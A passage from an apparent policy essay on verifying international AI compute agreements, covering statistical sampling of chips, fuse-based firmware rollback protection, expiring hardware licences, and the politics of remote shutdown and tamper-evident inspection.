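| 5,000 (5%) | 59 | 58 days |
| 1,000 (1%) | About 300 | 289 days |
| 100 (0.1%) | About 3,000 | 8 years |
| 10 (0.01%) | About 25,900 | 79 years |
| 1 (0.001%) | 95,000 | 792 years |

If the agreement set its limit at 10^25 operations, sampling a few hundred chips would catch most serious cheating at a single site. But an owner with ten such sites could leave 1,000 chips uncommitted at each and combine them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run. Inspectors should therefore treat all of a state's chips as one population. This requires little extra sampling, because the sample size depends mainly on the percentage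 of uncommitted chips. For a million chips with 1% uncommitted, a sample of 300 is still about right.

The tolerance would also have to shrink over time. Ansari points out that better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability, so 100 uncommitted chips could matter more in five years than they do today.

Sampling is close to useless if a single altered chip can do the damage. Harack and colleagues give the example of a chip inside a trusted group that handles the other side's confidential data. If compromised, that chip could leak everything the group processes, and finding it with 95% confidence would require inspecting 95,000 of the 100,000 chips.

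The owner must also have no chance to prepare. Committing a chip may take only a restart, so an owner who learned on Monday which 300 chips the inspectors would test on Tuesday could commit those 300 overnight and leave the rest uncommitted. The inspectors should choose the chips on site and keep control of them until they have finished testing.

Inspectors also need a complete list of chips to sample from, since a sample can't include a chip that the owner never declared. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips from the factory onwards over searching for secret data centres. Identifying each chip on the list can be fairly simple. Harack and colleagues mention adhesive glitter, which forms a random pattern that an inspector can photograph and compare at the next visit.

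At ten minutes a chip, testing 300 chips would take 50 hours of work, and testing 3,000 would take 500. The inspectors could spread the 3,000 tests evenly over ten visits. If 0.1% of the chips were uncommitted, each visit would have about a 26% chance of finding one, and all ten together would have about a 95% chance. This assumes that the inspectors test different chips each time and that the owner doesn't commit any of the remaining chips between visits.

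### What a reading proves

Inspectors can skip chips they have already tested because a blown fuse cannot be reset. If a chip's minimum version was 2 in March, it is still at least 2 in December. Most other findings in a data centre go out of date as soon as the inspectors leave. Inspectors would need to retest a chip only if the agreement raised the required minimum or somebody might have replaced or altered the chip.

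The fuses do not record when the owner burned them. If the owner burned a chip's fuses on 1 June and the chip passed inspection on 3 June, it could still have run version 3 throughout May. In that time, the owner might have trained a forbidden model, forged reports or copied the chip's keys. An inspection at entry therefore cannot show how the owner used the chip before burning the fuses. If the agreement restricts models that already exist, the states have to check for those separately.

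An owner who has extracted the root secret, as researchers did on Milan, can forge an attestation report showing any minimum firmware version. Besides reading the reported minimum, inspectors should therefore try to start an old signed release on each chip they sample, as an ordinary auditor would.

An owner might respond by presenting doctored chips that refuse old firmware during the test. Inspectors can match each chip to the identity it had at entry, and take a few away to open and examine. O'Gara and colleagues say existing counters of this kind still need rigorous testing, because they were designed with other attackers in mind and an agreement would make them a much more attractive target.

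Frequent checks between visits could make a downgrade easier to notice. Harack and colleagues describe a system in which each chip answers a cryptographic challenge every few seconds. Changing the startup firmware normally requires a restart, which would interrupt the answers. The system does not work if the owner has copied the chip's key, because another computer could then answer in its place. AI chips fail and need maintenance quite often, so a missed answer would be a reason to look more closely but weak evidence of cheating by itself.

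### What happens if the owner refuses

An owner may have an honest reason to miss a deadline, such as a new release that crashes its machines. The agreement could let the owner switch off the affected chips until the maker supplies a better fix. The owner would lose computing time, but no chips would be running flawed firmware.

If the owner keeps using the unpatched chips, the mildest response is to assume that they run at full capacity on work that counts toward the limit. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which a data centre shows that its unverified chips do not have enough hours left to break the limit. At the rate assumed above, 1,000 unpatched chips could perform about 10^24 operations in 30 days, a tenth of a 10^25 limit. The verifier could count that amount against the owner's allowance. If all 100,000 chips were unpatched, they could reach the limit in three days.

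Trade terms could also pressure a state to update its chips. Petrie suggests making updates a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future chip purchases. This might persuade a state that imports its chips but not one that makes its own.

#### Licences that expire

A stronger response is to have the chip itself enforce the patch requirement. In Petrie's 2024 design, each signed licence names one chip and allows it a certain number of clock cycles. The example licence covers 10^15 cycles, or about a week at 1.6 billion cycles a second. The regulator could renew licences only for chips that have proved they meet the current minimum version. An owner who refused to patch would run out of licences within about a week, unless it had saved some up. To prevent stockpiling, Petrie proposes that owners prove they have used their earlier licences before they get more.

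However, this design puts the licence check in the firmware, so expiring licences can enforce later updates only after the chip has committed to a minimum firmware version that excludes every release with a missing or faulty check.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes moving the licence check into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small blocks across the chip would each control an essential component, such as an adder or a data switch, and would stop working without a recent licence. Each block would generate a random number that the licence must match, so an owner could not reuse an old licence. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area. In the main design, the blocks hold the licensing authority's public key and no secrets, so reading the chip's contents would not help anyone forge a licence.

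This would stop an owner from avoiding the licence check by changing the firmware. It would not make the proof of patching more reliable, because an owner with a leaked root secret could send a false report of the minimum version and receive a genuine licence.

#### Who issues the licences

Licences also give power to whoever controls the licensing system. Harack and colleagues compare three arrangements. If the owner runs the system and the verifier only watches, the owner can leave the agreement and keep using its chips. If the verifier runs it, the owner has more to lose by leaving, but the verifier can also shut down the owner's chips during an unrelated dispute. If several parties share control, no single state can stop the chips, although the owner still depends on outsiders.

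Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shutdown is political and expects many states to reject a system that gives one country such leverage. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), often a model for proposed AI agreements, inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states but cannot shut the sites down.

A licence could allow a milder penalty than a shutdown. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of licences that set how fast the hardware may run, which would let states respond to one another in small steps. An owner that missed a deadline by a week might lose 10% of its computing speed until it committed the release.

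Accidentally losing every copy of the licensing keys would permanently disable the chips, so Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and using hardware that requires several parties to cooperate before anyone can use a key. Petrie also suggests making each licence last for days, to allow time to restore a broken connection. However, a state that refuses to patch its chips could then keep using them until the current licence expires.

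Built-in rules might also make an agreement less likely to collapse suddenly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a state able to make its own chips could still leave by making new, unrestricted ones, but that this would take time and let others react. The 2024 flexHEG memo expressed hope that such rules would remove the need for chip registries and inspections, but the 2025 report says states would probably still have to track chips to some degree.

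### How much protection is enough

Petrie argues for starting with firmware mainly because it is faster. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. Existing chips could have the firmware within a year, while new hardware would take two to four years. An agreement signed soon would have to cover chips that states already own, whose circuits cannot be changed.

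Petrie accepted that physical attacks could defeat the design but expected them to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. The attack on Milan makes this less reassuring, because it needed no physical access and an owner could automate it across a data centre. Nobody has shown publicly that an AI accelerator has the same weakness. An agreement that relies on firmware should still include independent testing of the particular chips it covers, as Petrie recommended.

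Ansari argues that protection against a state does not have to be perfect, because a state's laboratory can open and alter individual chips but not, in practice, thousands of them. Ansari therefore proposes tamper evidence as the standard, comparable to the IAEA's inspections, so that an attack leaves traces for inspectors to find. CNAS also thinks tamper evidence may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally.

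Tamper evidence is a reasonable standard for a state that wants to avoid being caught, but a seal on the case would not reveal an attack through the server's management controller. Inspectors would also have to examine the fuses and the contents of the flash. They would have to visit often, because an owner with 5,000 uncommitted chips could perform 10^25 operations three times between visits six months apart. Tamper evidence offers little protection against a state that has decided to leave the agreement openly.

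Lennart Heim, who studies computing power as a tool of AI policy, has warned with Anderljung and Belfield that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties and that central control of computing could entrench existing inequalities of power (cited in Ansari). A government could use firmware that reports on a rival's chips to also watch its own companies and researchers. This is a good reason to limit what the agreed firmware may report and to let outsiders read its code.

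Ansari also cites Heim and colleagues, who found that protected hardware could not yet verify a workload in detail without revealing the customer's code or data. Patching cannot solve that problem. A chip with the right minimum version can reliably attest to its firmware, but the agreement concerns what the chip computes.

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after about five years of serious work. They see promise in on-chip mechanisms, but two rivals could trust those only by examining how the chip was designed and made, and the companies involved would resist revealing trade secrets. The report therefore focuses more on separate devices around the chips, such as network equipment that records the traffic passing through it. These devices could use older, simpler technology that both sides can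 inspect.

Such devices would also have firmware with flaws to patch and old versions to block. But the two states could plan for this from the start, with a jointly created signing key, plenty of fuses, and attestation keys that depend on the code. They would have none of these advantages with the accelerators they already own. For those, Scher and Thiergart argue that access to the site can often make up for technology that isn't ready. Under an agreement signed in the next year or two, inspectors and cameras would have to provide most of the verification, and the minimum version would be an inexpensive additional check.
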